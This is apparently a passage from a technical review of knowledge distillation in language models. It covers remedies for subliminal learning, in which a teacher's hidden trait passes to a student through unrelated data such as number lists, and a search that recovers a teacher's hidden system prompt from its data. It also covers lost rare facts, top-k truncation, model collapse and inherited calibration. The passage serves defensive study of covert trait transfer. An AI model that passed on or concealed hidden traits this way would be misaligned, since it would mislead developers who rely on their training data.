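Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, added a penalty that keeps the student close to its original self early in training:

loss = H(teacher's text, q) + λ(t) × KL(p₀ ‖ q)

Here p₀ is the student's distribution before training, q is its current distribution, and λ(t) stays at 1 for the first of three passes through the data, then falls steadily to 0. They tested animal preferences in five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, training them on number lists and on worked solutions to maths problems. The table shows average changes from the untrained model, in percentage points. The trait columns give the change in the probability that the model names the teacher's animal.

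| Training | Trait, through numbers | Trait, through maths solutions | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control data, no preference | +0.03 | −0.17 | +25.2 |
| Biased data, ordinary training | +3.0 | +3.32 | +23.0 |
| Biased data, early penalty | +0.2 | +0.85 | +22.2 |

The penalty removed most of the trait and lowered maths scores by less than a point on average. But Llama-3-8B gained 27.5 points in maths with the penalty, compared with 34.8 without it, and Gemma still picked up 4.14 points of the trait, down from 13.32. Applying the penalty late in training worked less well, probably because the student had already acquired the preference. The method also stopped a student that learned maths from French solutions from answering English questions in French. Yanagisawa and colleagues didn't test it on an attitude to harm.

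Their other two remedies were less reliable. Paraphrasing the prompts often left the trait in place, and freezing the early layers of the network reduced it only partly while increasingly harming maths performance. Leaving out divergence tokens is hard in practice because a developer can find them only by comparing the teacher with a version that has a different trait, and so must already suspect which trait to look for. Replacing some of a suspect teacher's answers with those of an unmodified teacher is simpler, but the developer needs a teacher they trust. Tang and Yen found that this replacement raised harm avoidance without a significant loss of accuracy.

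Developers can also search the data for a hidden trait before training on it. Hu and colleagues reasoned that if a teacher wrote the data under a system prompt s\*, then among all prompts s the original one gives the lowest average loss, because that loss equals a constant plus

KL( p(· | x, s\*) ‖ p(· | x, s) )

which is zero when s = s\*. They search for a readable prompt that makes an untrained copy of the model most likely to have written the data. On number lists from teachers that loved cats, dogs, eagles or owls, the recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. The best existing method managed 7, and the other seven found none. The search still worked on data that mixed biased and unrelated examples, as long as the mixture was strong enough to change a student. It was less dependable when the researchers had steered the teacher instead of prompting it.

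## Why are rare skills and rare facts often lost?

The tail consists of inputs, facts and behaviours that seldom come up, such as an obscure programming language or the founding date of a village. A student can lose part of the tail and barely change its benchmark score. If one prompt in 10,000 needs a skill and the student loses it completely, the student's overall accuracy falls by at most 0.01 percentage points. A benchmark of 1,000 questions drawn from the same prompts has a 90% chance of not testing the skill at all.

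A rare skill can disappear because the transfer set contains no example of it, because losing it barely raises the training loss, because the student is too small to hold it, or because the teacher has low confidence in it.

### Gaps in the transfer set

Suppose a developer draws N prompts at random, and a fraction r of all prompts call on a certain skill. The chance that the transfer set contains no example of it is

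(1 − r)^N ≈ e^(−rN)

For a transfer set of 50,000 prompts, this gives:

| How often the skill comes up | Expected examples | Chance of no example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | practically zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 95% |

The developer would need about 460,000 prompts for a 99% chance of getting even one example of the 1-in-100,000 skill. The 1-in-10,000 skill will almost certainly appear, but five examples may be too few to teach it. If the teacher gets only 40% of those prompts right and the developer discards wrong answers, the student trains on two examples on average, with a 14% chance of getting none.

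A student can have a skill that none of its distillation examples exercise. If it already has the skill, it may keep it, although fine-tuning on other material can weaken it. With soft targets, a student can even gain such a skill during distillation. One small network learned to recognise digits from its teacher's outputs on random noise, but it started from the same weights as its teacher, which most students don't.

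On-policy distillation can also miss rare behaviours, because the teacher scores only what the student writes. In the *ErrOPD* experiments, students picked up a teacher's error only if they already made it in at least about one sample in a thousand. A similar threshold probably applies to useful rare behaviours.

In *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models*, Cha and Cho (2025) found that distillation lowered recall (how much of the distribution the student covers) and raised precision (the quality of what it produces), both in a simulation with mixtures of bell curves and in the SmolLM2 family of language models. They consider this tradeoff worthwhile for uses such as instruction following, where quality matters more than variety. Their result doesn't show which parts of the distribution the student loses, and any of the four causes could contribute to the drop in recall.

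### How little the loss penalises a dropped behaviour

Even when the transfer set calls on a rare behaviour, learning it may reduce the student's training loss only slightly. Suppose the teacher asks a clarifying question before 1% of its answers, and the student does so before 0.01%. The table compares this gap with the same hundredfold drop in a common behaviour, and with dropping the rare behaviour entirely. Values are in nats, the unit of KL divergence when it is calculated with natural logarithms.

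| Teacher's rate | Student's rate | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5% | 1.96 | 0.66 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.036 | 0.009 |
| 1% | 0 | unlimited | 0.010 |

Under either divergence, the penalty for losing the rare behaviour is more than 50 times smaller than the penalty for losing the common one. A student with limited capacity therefore reduces its loss much more by improving on common behaviours than on rare ones.

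As the student's rate approaches zero (the last row), forward KL grows without limit, while reverse KL never exceeds 0.010 nats. At the rates in the second row, reverse KL pushes the student towards the missing behaviour about 20 times more weakly than forward KL, as it did with teacher errors that the student hardly ever made. Forward KL is therefore the safer choice for preserving rare skills and facts, despite the odd outputs it can cause in a small student.

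### Keeping only the teacher's most probable tokens

Forward KL protects rare tokens only if the student trains on the teacher's probabilities for them, and developers often discard those. Modern vocabularies contain 128,000 to 262,000 tokens. According to *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025), storing every probability for a trillion tokens of text would take 128 petabytes with Llama 3's vocabulary. Many developers therefore store only the k most probable tokens at each position (top-k truncation). *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) lists published values of k from 10 to 128.

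The effect on the tail depends on how the developer computes the loss. One common method rescales the k probabilities kept from the teacher to add up to one and compares them with the student's full distribution. If the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the developer keeps the top two, the target becomes 0.67, 0.33 and 0. Training then pushes the student's probability for the third token towards zero.

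Truncated distillation, which keeps only the teacher's top k tokens, teaches rare facts poorly when the next token in the training text, such as an unusual surname, falls outside that top k. Yuan, Li and Xu (2026) derived the gradients for this case in *Let the Data Decide*. If the student gives the token probability q, ordinary training pushes its logit up with strength 1 − q, while truncated distillation pushes it down with strength q. Because q is tiny for a rare token, the downward push does little harm. The student loses more by missing the strong upward push that would have taught it the name.

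Another method rescales the teacher's and the student's probabilities for the k tokens, so that the loss depends only on the ratios within each set. Khanbayov and Kurban prove that this loss does not constrain the total probability of all other tokens. In their example, teacher and student both give four tokens 80% of the probability and all others 20%. Lowering the student's logits for the four tokens by the same amount raises the share of the others from 20% to 60%, but the loss stays at zero.

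They tested this with k = 256 by distilling Llama-3.1-8B into Llama-3.2-1B without training on the true text. The teacher gave 2.2% of its probability to tokens outside its top 256. A student trained on the full distribution gave those tokens 4.7%, and a student trained on the truncated distribution gave them 7.8%. Adding ordinary next-token training lowered the truncated student's figure to 5.4%. The truncated student's excess probability went mostly to common word fragments such as "re" and "un", so its larger tail did not mean it had more rare knowledge.

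### Does sampling the tail help?

Anshumann and colleagues store tokens drawn at random from the teacher's distribution instead of the top k tokens. A token with probability 0.001 turns up in about one draw in a thousand, and the samples match the full distribution on average. The researchers trained a 300-million-parameter student with a 3-billion-parameter teacher, and a 3-billion-parameter student with Llama-3-8B as the teacher. The loss in the table measures how badly each student predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. The benchmark score is an average over language-understanding tasks.

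| Training signal | Loss, 300-million student | Loss, 3-billion student | Benchmark score, 3-billion student |
|---|---|---|---|
| True text only | 2.81 | 2.37 | 55.6 |
| Top 12 tokens | 2.87 | 2.50 | 56.6 |
| Top 50 tokens | 2.80 | 2.40 | 57.1 |
| About 12 sampled tokens | 2.75 | 2.35 | 57.5 |
| Full distribution | 2.75 | 2.34 | 57.5 |

Students trained on about 12 sampled tokens per position did nearly as well as those trained on the full distribution, because the two methods gave similar gradients. In the small student, the gradient from 12 sampled tokens was within 4 degrees of the full-distribution gradient, while the gradient from the 12 most likely tokens was 58 degrees away.

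The 3-billion-parameter student trained on the teacher's top 12 tokens predicted text worse than the student trained without a teacher, but it had a higher benchmark score. A developer who looked only at the benchmark would have concluded that truncation did no harm. The student's prediction loss also reflects overconfidence in the top tokens, so it does not measure only how well the student predicts unlikely tokens.

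A remedy that needs fewer resources adds one extra token that carries all the remaining probability, for both teacher and student. With 50 tokens per position, this lowered the small student's loss from 2.80 to 2.77. A student trained on the full distribution still did better, and Anshumann and colleagues conclude that the student needs to learn the probabilities of individual tail tokens as well as their total. *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation* (Huang and Wei, 2026) uses the same extra token for on-policy training with reverse KL. Without it, the student's tail probability and entropy could rise steadily during training, and its accuracy fell.

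Studies disagree about how much truncation matters in practice. Khanbayov and Kurban cite several that found it harmless or even helpful. In their own off-policy tests, two Qwen3 students did slightly better with the teacher's top 1,024 tokens than with its full distribution. Truncation did much more harm in their on-policy experiment, which distilled Qwen3-8B into Qwen3-0.6B with k = 100. With truncation, the student's KL from the teacher was 0.45 instead of 0.42 at positions where the teacher was fairly certain, and 4.03 instead of 0.59 where it was uncertain.

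The share of probability that truncation discards is a poor guide to how much damage it does. Khanbayov and Kurban cite work by Shen, Chen and Mao on tool use (a language model calling outside programs), in which the kept tokens held 99.99% of the probability but truncation still dropped tokens that decided which call the model made.

### Is the student too small?

A small network has less room for rare skills and facts, however it is trained. Hooker and colleagues reported in 2019 that pruning image classifiers, which means removing many of their weights, barely changed overall accuracy but disproportionately reduced accuracy on rare kinds of example. No teacher was involved, so small size can cause these losses without distillation.

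Khanbayov and Kurban's off-policy runs also suggest that student size matters more than truncation. With Qwen3-8B as the teacher and k = 64, the KL from the teacher was 0.825 for a 0.6-billion-parameter student and 0.430 for a 1.7-billion-parameter one. Raising k to 1,024 lowered the smaller student's KL only to 0.731. These figures are averages over all text, though, and don't isolate the tail.

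*Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2026) compares distilled students with a control student of the same size at two stages of training to test whether distillation adds to the effect of model size.

### Better reasoning, weaker recall

Mid-training is a stage between pretraining and instruction training in which a model still predicts the next token, but on a smaller, carefully chosen corpus. He et al. used OLMo-2, a family of open models, with students of 1 billion parameters and instruction-tuned teachers of 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The pretraining students started from random weights and trained on 100 billion tokens. The mid-training students started from a model already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained on another 60 billion. Both groups used the same mixture of web text, mathematics, scientific papers,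 Wikipedia and instruction data.

In pretraining, a moderate weight on forward KL improved both reasoning and factual recall compared with ordinary next-token training. In mid-training, distillation still improved reasoning, but no setting beat the control on factual recall. The table gives average scores after mid-training with the 7-billion-parameter teacher. The two standard distilled students used α = 0.5.

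| Student | Reasoning | Recall of facts, open questions | Knowledge and common sense, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, no teacher | 26.1 | 30.3 | 41.3 |
| Distilled, forward KL | 36.1 | 29.0 | 47.0 |
| Distilled, reverse KL | 38.8 | 28.5 | 47.7 |
| Distilled only where the teacher is confident | 44.7 | 29.3 | 49.3 |

Distilled students lost 1.3 to 1.8 points in recall but gained 10 points or more in reasoning. They also did better on multiple-choice questions, so their general knowledge didn't decline in every respect. They fell behind only when they had to produce a fact without answer options to choose from.

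The control student was the same size as the distilled students and stored the facts they missed, so limited capacity doesn't explain the difference. He and colleagues attribute it to the teacher's uncertainty, combined with what the student already knows.

The entropy of the teacher's distribution measures its uncertainty about the next token. It is low when the teacher favours a single token and high when the teacher spreads its probability over many. Entropy was lower on mathematics and instruction data than on web text. Within every kind of text, the teacher's first choice matched the actual next token less often when entropy was higher.

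He and colleagues then sorted the factual questions into five equal groups by the 7-billion-parameter teacher's entropy at the first token of the answer. By the end of pretraining, an ordinary student had learned 67% of the facts in the lowest-entropy group and 5% of those in the highest. So the facts a student still has to learn in mid-training are mostly ones the teacher is unsure of.

The gradient of the blended loss shows why a teacher's uncertainty about a fact makes it harder for the student to learn. If the teacher gives the correct token probability p and the student gives it q, the upward push on the student's logit for that token is (1 − α) + αp − q, compared with 1 − q in ordinary training. For a fact the student doesn't know, q is close to zero. At α = 0.5, the push is about 0.95 if the teacher gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, which is nearly as strong as in ordinary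 training. If the teacher gives it 0.02, the push falls to about 0.51. In the study, the push for the highest-entropy facts was about half as strong as in ordinary training, and the distilled students fell furthest behind on those facts.

The last row of the table shows the results of a remedy based on this explanation. It applies reverse KL to the 20% of tokens in each batch with the lowest teacher entropy, and ordinary training on the true text to the rest. When He and colleagues chose the 20% at random instead, recall fell by another 0.8 points and reasoning by 6.5. The teacher's confidence therefore helps identify the tokens where distillation is useful.

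The loss of recall also disappeared after the researchers gave every student the same instruction training. The control then averaged 27.5 on factual recall, the forward-KL student 27.4 and the student trained with the selective method 28.2. The gap closed partly because the control forgot more during instruction training. These results are better evidence that distillation slows the learning of obscure facts than that it permanently removes them.

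### Teachers that are weak on rare classes

In image classification, a rare class is one with few training photographs, so researchers can measure performance on it directly. In *SiNGER*, Yu, Jeong and colleagues (2025) distilled a large vision model into one with about a fiftieth of its parameters, using two methods that match the teacher's internal features. They tested the models on iNaturalist 2019, a set of species photographs in which some species are much more common than others.

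| Model | Accuracy, common classes | Accuracy, rare classes |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 74.2% | 61.2% |
| Small model, undistilled | 48.1% | 32.2% |
| Small model, distilled with SiNGER | 48.4% | 25.0% |
| Small model, distilled with FitNet | 44.7% | 26.5% |

The SiNGER student matched the undistilled model on common classes but fell 7 points behind on rare ones, a gap of about 130 of the 1,819 rare-class photographs. The same method beat the undistilled model on several other benchmarks, including general image classification and depth estimation.

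The researchers think the gap arises because the student inherits the teacher's uncertainty about rare classes. The gap is clear, but the evidence for this cause is weak. The teacher's entropy was almost the same on rare classes (6.65) as on common ones (6.63). The undistilled small model had slightly higher entropy than the teacher on rare classes and still beat both distilled students on them. The students also copied the teacher's features, not its class predictions, so they were not trained directly on its uncertainty about a species.

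Work on teachers trained with unbalanced data gives a better-supported explanation. Lukasik and colleagues argued in *Teacher's Pet* (2021) that distillation can lower accuracy on classes with few examples while raising the average, because the student copies and amplifies the teacher's mistakes on those classes. In *Distilling Balanced Knowledge from a Biased Teacher*, Kim (2025) compared two teachers trained on CIFAR-100, one with equal numbers of images per class and one with many images for some classes and few for others. The balanced teacher gave common, medium and rare classes 35%, 32% and 32% of its probability, while the unbalanced teacher gave them 44%, 30% and 26%.

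Kim then split the forward KL by group. If P(G) is the total probability that the teacher gives to group G,

KL(p ‖ q) = KL between the group totals + Σ P(G) × KL within group G

An unbalanced teacher distorts both parts. The student learns from the group totals to guess common classes too often. The factor P(G) gives the least weight to differences between rare classes, so the student learns least about telling them apart. Kim's remedy balances the group totals and weights every group equally. He reports that accuracy on rare classes rises and that students outperform their teachers in nearly all cases.

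*Balancing Knowledge Distillation for Imbalance Learning with Bilevel Optimization* (Nguyen, Phan and Ta, 2026) compares the overall accuracy of ordinary distillation and methods designed for unbalanced data when the largest class has 100 times as many training images as the smallest.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 77.2% | 45.9% |
| Small model, labels only | 71.0% | 42.4% |
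| Small model, ordinary distillation | 70.1% | 42.9% |
| Small model, distillation weighted towards rare classes | 77.7% | 46.1% |

Ordinary distillation barely changed the student's accuracy. The weighted version, an existing method called Balanced Knowledge Distillation, raised it by about 7 points on CIFAR-10 and 4 on CIFAR-100 with the same teacher. So the unbalanced teacher contained useful information about the classes that the standard loss failed to transfer.

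### Repeated training on generated data

Losses in the tail can add up when developers train each model on text from the one before. Shumailov and colleagues described this process, model collapse, in 2023 and again in *Nature* in 2024. In Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, the training data for round t is a mixture:

data(t) = (1 − λ) × human data + λ × output of model t

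where λ is the share of generated data.

Rare behaviours tend to be lost first because a finite set of samples can miss them entirely. Suppose a behaviour makes up 0.1% of human text, each model copies the frequencies in its training data exactly, and each trains only on 1,000 samples from the previous model. The chance that the behaviour has disappeared is 37% after one round of sampling, 53% after two and 73% after five. Once a set of samples lacks it, no later model can recover it. Sampling at a low temperature or from only the top few tokens speeds up the loss, because it removes rare outputs before the next model can train on them.

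Xie and Hu report that repeated training on generated data, with no human data, ends with a single outcome. The early signs are lower entropy, fewer distinct phrases and worse results on rare names and subjects. Including human text in every round restores the missing behaviours, and several studies in the review found that adding generated data to the human data, instead of replacing it, prevents or slows the collapse. The review is less clear about how much generated data is safe. It reports that even a small proportion can cause collapse, but also that a mixture stays stable if the proportion of generated data is below a limit that depends on the task.

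Most distillation happens in a single round, with a stronger teacher and often a student already trained on human text. The results on model collapse therefore have little bearing on a single student and are more relevant to a series of models in which each learns mainly from the one before.

### Where distillation helps the tail

Distillation sometimes helps a student learn rare facts or skills. In the pretraining experiments by He and colleagues, students trained with forward KL learned more of the facts that the teacher was confident about than the control did. They had no advantage on facts the teacher was unsure of.

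Yuan and colleagues at Baidu found nearly the opposite of the mid-training result. They cut DeepSeek-V3 to 24 billion parameters in three steps, distilling after each. They trained two copies of the resulting model on the same 100 billion tokens, one on the true text and the other on DeepSeek-V3.1's top 256 probabilities. For two tests, the table gives the share of problems the model solved in at least one of many attempts, which shows whether it can still produce a correct solution.

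| Test | Before this training | Trained on true text | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, recall of facts | 54.2 | 54.7 | 55.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, exam questions | 39.0 | 44.0 | 39.7 |
| MATH-500, at least one success in 16 | 30.0 | 60.8 | 30.9 |
| AIME 2025, at least one success in 128 | 3.3 | 23.3 | 0.0 |

Here distillation slightly improved factual recall and had almost no effect on mathematics, while ordinary training doubled the MATH-500 result. The TriviaQA gain is under a point and comes from one training run of each kind, so it is weak evidence that distillation helps with facts, but the gap in mathematics is too large to dismiss.

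The students' earlier training probably explains much of the disagreement. The Baidu student came from a line of models that had already been trained by distillation on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the teacher may have had little left to add in mathematics, where the student's performance hardly changed. The OLMo-2 student had never been trained by distillation. Neither group tested this explanation. The remedies also conflict. Yuan and colleagues got their best results by distilling on general text and using ordinary training for mathematics and code, while He and colleagues distilled only where the teacher was most confident, which favours mathematics and instruction data.

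## Does the student inherit the teacher's calibration?

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. A student that has lost some rare facts does less harm if its confidence falls along with its accuracy, because users can then tell which answers to check.

Researchers usually measure this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort a model's N predictions into bins by confidence, compare accuracy with average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps:

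ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × | accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ) |

|Bₘ| is the number of predictions in bin m. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is 90% confident on 60 of them and gets 45 right (75%), and it is 60% confident on the other 40 and gets 26 right (65%). The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, or 11 percentage points.

Some studies use a coarser measure, the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy. In the example these are 78% and 71%. The gap is only 7 points because underconfidence on the second group offsets some of the overconfidence on the first. The gap can't exceed the ECE, so a large gap proves poor calibration, but a poorly calibrated model can also have a small gap.

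A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) even if its confidence doesn't help users pick out the right answers. For example, a model that is 40% confident in every answer and right 40% of the time has an ECE of zero.

### Token probabilities, stated confidence and abstention

A model's "confidence" can mean the probability it computes for a token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter B directly measures the model's confidence in answer B. Confidence is harder to measure in free text, because the model may divide its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", which mean the same thing. Researchers can instead sample several answers and count how many agree.

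A model can also state its confidence in words, as in "I'm 90% sure". It learns these phrases from its training text, so they may not match its token probabilities. Abstaining, for example by answering "I don't know", is a separate decision, so a model could have perfectly calibrated token probabilities and still never abstain.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey by Lin, Lan and colleagues, cites evidence that a model can be well calibrated in one respect and unreliable in another. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that large models' token probabilities were roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that training on human preferences could make the models' stated confidence less reliable. Kalai and Vempala proved in 2024 that a calibrated language model must still invent some facts, at a rate at least as high as the share of facts that appear only once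 in its training data.

Distillation can therefore pass on one kind of confidence without the others. Soft targets contain the teacher's token probabilities. Finished answers contain the teacher's stated confidence and its abstentions, but its probabilities can be estimated from them only if there are many samples for each prompt.

### How the training signal changes the result

Busbridge and colleagues tested this with 198-million-parameter students whose teachers were well calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.4% and 0.6%. They trained some students on the teacher's full next-token distribution and others only on its most likely token. They then scored each student against the real next token in the text and, separately, against the teacher's most likely token.

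An invented case shows what to expect. Suppose a well-calibrated teacher gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Student trained on | Student's confidence in the first token | How often that token is right in real text | How often it is the teacher's top choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| Top choice only | 100% | 60% | 100% |

Only calibration against real text shows whether a user can trust a student's confidence. In measurements, students trained on the teacher's full distribution were well calibrated against real text but underconfident when scored against the teacher's top choice. Students trained on the top choice were well calibrated against that choice but overconfident against real text, although less so when the teacher was larger.

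When Busbridge and colleagues raised the training data from about 4 billion tokens to 128 billion, students trained on the teacher's full output distribution became better calibrated against real text, while students trained only on its top choice for each token became worse calibrated.

When a developer trains a student on text sampled from a teacher, the sampling temperature affects the student's calibration. Suppose the teacher gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Repeated samples at temperature 1 preserve those probabilities. At temperature 0.5, the teacher produces the tokens with probabilities of about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the student learns to be too sure of the first. This overconfidence is greatest when the teacher always produces its most likely token.

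A small student can stay calibrated even when it can't match its teacher. Suppose the student can't tell apart two equally common contexts, each with the same two possible next words. The teacher gives the first word a probability of 0.9 in one context and 0.5 in the other. Minimizing forward KL leads the student to give that word 0.7 in both, and if the teacher is calibrated, the word will be correct 70% of the time across the two contexts. Minimizing reverse KL gives 0.75 instead, so that student would be 5 points overconfident.

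This also fits the study's finding that the student had most trouble matching its teacher at the positions where the teacher was most confident. A student that knows less than its teacher should be less confident, so copying the teacher's confidence exactly would have made it overconfident.

### Students of overconfident teachers

*FIRST* (Shum, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is an early report of language models inheriting poor calibration from their teachers. The paper found that fine-tuned Llama models gave too much probability to their first choice and too little to their next few, and that students distilled from such a model showed the same pattern.

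Shum and colleagues corrected the teacher's probabilities before distillation, using only its five most likely tokens. They first tried label smoothing, which takes a fixed amount from the top token and divides it equally among the other four. This can change the order of the tokens. For example, moving 0.10 lowers a top token from 0.50 to 0.40 and raises a second token from 0.45 to 0.475. They then switched to temperature scaling, which preserves the order, and chose the temperature that gave the lowest expected calibration error on held-out data. They report an average gain of 2.3% in accuracy and 10% less miscalibration.

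Shum and colleagues attribute the teacher's overconfidence to hard labels, which push the probability of one token towards 1. Hard labels can't be the whole explanation, because the teachers in Busbridge and colleagues' study also learned from them (the actual next token) and were well calibrated. Over enough text, hard labels average out to the true frequencies of the next token. Overconfidence is probably more likely when a large model makes several passes over a small fine-tuning set and starts to memorise it.

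Brown and Russell (2026), in *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, found a much larger error on AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra problems with five answer choices. The teacher was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and each student was a classifier with 86 million parameters. They trained one student on the teacher's answer probabilities. For the second, they used a probe, a small network that predicts the answer from the teacher's hidden states (the activations of its inner layers).

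| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 74.5% | 44.7% |
| Student of the teacher's probabilities | 48% | 26.6% |
| Probe of the teacher's hidden states | 52% | 50.3% |
| Student of the probe | 35.5% | 29.4% |

The teacher's confidence was 30 points above its accuracy, and its student's was 21 points above. The student distilled from the probe was only 6 points overconfident. Both students had the same architecture and training questions, and both losses gave the true answers a weight of 0.3, so the soft targets explain the difference. This is good evidence that a student's confidence depends on its teacher's.

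The probe added little accuracy, since a student trained only on the true answers scored 29.3%. The probe was also trained on the true answers, so its good calibration may come partly from them and not only from the teacher's hidden states. Brown and Russell compared only averages, so the second student's 6-point gap could hide larger errors at particular confidence levels. The method also needs access to the teacher's hidden states, which commercial services usually don't provide.

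### Three kinds of teacher

*Beyond Dark Knowledge* (Medina, Honeine and colleagues, 2026) compared image classification teachers with different calibration and distilled four of them into a small network of about 2.6 million parameters, with and without mixup. Here mixup means that teacher and student both classify a blend of two training photographs, mixed in a random proportion. On CIFAR-100 the students learned only from the teacher, at temperature 2. The table shows average confidence minus accuracy in percentage points, so positive numbers mean overconfidence. In every cell, the ECE is within a point of the size of this gap.

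| Teacher | Kind of teacher | Teacher's gap | Student without mixup | Student with mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Large | Strong, well calibrated | −0.3 | +3.5 | +1.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | Strong, well calibrated | +1.2 | +4.7 | +3.0 |
| ResNet152V2 | Accurate but overconfident | +6.2 | +6.0 | +4.8 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Weak, underconfident | −2.9 | −3.1 | −3.6 |

Without mixup, the students of the last two teachers each copied their teacher's error almost exactly. These two teachers had nearly the same accuracy (82.6% and 82.0%), although Medina and colleagues call one accurate and the other weak. The more important difference is that one was overconfident and the other underconfident.

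The students of the two best teachers were more overconfident than their teachers. The ConvNeXt-Large teacher was 92% confident and 92% accurate, but its student trained without mixup was 86% confident and only 83% accurate. In the language-model experiments, the students stayed calibrated. The difference may arise because the image students trained repeatedly on a small set of photographs that their teachers had already learned.

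Mixup lowered confidence relative to accuracy in every row, which helped the overconfident students and made the underconfident one slightly worse. Raising the temperature had a similar effect. As it rose from 2 to 10, the ECE of the ViT-B/16 student with mixup fell from 3.2 to 1.6 points, while that of the ConvNeXt-Tiny student rose from 3.6 to 6.7. Neither method of softening the targets is therefore a general remedy for poor calibration.

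On ImageNet, the ConvNeXt-Tiny teacher had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 15.2 points and its student 19.4, even though the student was more accurate. The student's average confidence was only 6.2 points above its accuracy, so large amounts of overconfidence and underconfidence must have partly cancelled out in the average. Students of the other three teachers had an ECE of about 4 points, lower than their teachers'.

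A control student trained without a teacher on CIFAR-100 had an ECE of 14.2 points, worse than any distilled student. But for a control that used mixup, Medina and colleagues report an accuracy of 81.1%, an average confidence of 91.2% and an ECE of 4.8 points. These figures can't all be correct, because ECE can't be smaller than the gap between accuracy and average confidence, which is 10.1 points here. Their figures for the ImageNet control have the same problem. The estimate of how much distillation improved calibration over ordinary training is therefore less reliable than the comparison between teachers and students.

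### Confident answers to questions the student can't answer

A student that trains on a teacher's finished text can also learn to sound sure of things it doesn't know, even if the teacher makes no mistakes. Suppose a teacher correctly answers 90 of 100 factual questions and says "I don't know" to the other 10, while the student can answer only 40 before training. The student is then trained to answer 50 questions whose answers it didn't know. It might memorise those 50 facts, but on new questions it has mainly learned the teacher's habit of answering, so it could invent answers to about half of them.

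The teacher's abstentions don't fix this, because they reflect gaps in the teacher's knowledge, not the student's. R-tuning, a 2024 method that Lin and colleagues describe, instead tests the model on each question first. It then adds a phrase to the training text that expresses certainty if the model answered correctly and uncertainty if it didn't. A developer could do the same with the student before distilling, but would need labelled answers and would have to test the student on the whole transfer set.

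If this argument is right, distilled students should make more factual errors. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) offer partial evidence in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* A hallucination is an invented or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. They tested released models on two sets of factual questions, the difficult SimpleQA and the easier TriviaQA. The table compares models that their developers had only distilled from stronger reasoning models with the models they started from.

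| Distilled student | SimpleQA accuracy, before → after | TriviaQA accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 student, Qwen 14B | 5.1% → 5.2% | 64.3% → 58.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 student, Qwen 32B | 9.7% → 7.4% | 64.1% → 63.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 student, Llama 8B | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 student, Llama 70B | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7.8% → 5.2% | 60.6% → 62.3% |

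Every student lost accuracy on average across the two tests. The Llama 8B student lost 9.6 points, and the others lost between 0.4 and 2.8. The four DeepSeek students probably didn't inherit this weakness from their teacher, because DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate than the non-reasoning model Yao and colleagues compared it with. It scored 28.5% against 23.8% on SimpleQA and 79.0% against 76.8% on TriviaQA.

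Yao and colleagues also tested four models, including R1, that were trained on worked reasoning examples and then with reinforcement learning. All four gained accuracy. Most models trained with reinforcement learning alone lost accuracy, so training other than distillation can also weaken factual recall.

Yao and colleagues also measured calibration on TriviaQA. They sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that agreed with the most common answer as the model's confidence. The 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek student had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.127, which was 0.015 higher than its starting model's, a rise small enough to be uncertain. Qwen3-14B had an ECE of 0.183, which was 0.073 higher than its starting model's.

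Some errors came from the reasoning itself. Among the wrong answers of one distilled Qwen model on TriviaQA, 17.9% contained reasoning that kept returning to the same flawed idea, compared with 5.8% for a model also trained with reinforcement learning. In one example, a student concluded in its reasoning that Freddie Keppard founded a jazz group, but wrote that it wasn't entirely confident. Its final answer to the user named a different man, Fred Hager, without expressing any doubt.

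The study doesn't prove that imitating a confident style causes hallucination. Yao and colleagues tested finished models that differed in both training data and length of training, and they acknowledge that a controlled experiment would need to vary these separately. They also reported only accuracy, which scores "I don't know" the same as an invented answer, so a student that abstained more often would appear to hallucinate more. A direct test would need to count wrong answers and abstentions separately, and compare the student with a control trained on answers that match its own knowledge.

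### Calibration in agents

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, such as searching files, running programs and reading the results. Its user needs to know partway through a run whether it is likely to succeed, so they can stop it if it isn't. A reliability estimator predicts the probability of success from the run so far.

Lin and colleagues define the calibration-transfer gap for such an estimator. Suppose it is calibrated for the teacher, so 80% of the teacher's runs succeed when it gives 0.8. The gap is its largest error when the student does the work:

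Δ = max over c of | P(the student's run succeeds, given an estimate of c) − c |

If the estimator gives 0.8 once an agent has found the faulty file, but the student fixes the bug in only half of such runs, the gap is at least 30 percentage points. Δ depends on both the estimator and the student, so it would be large even if the student's own stated confidence were perfectly calibrated.

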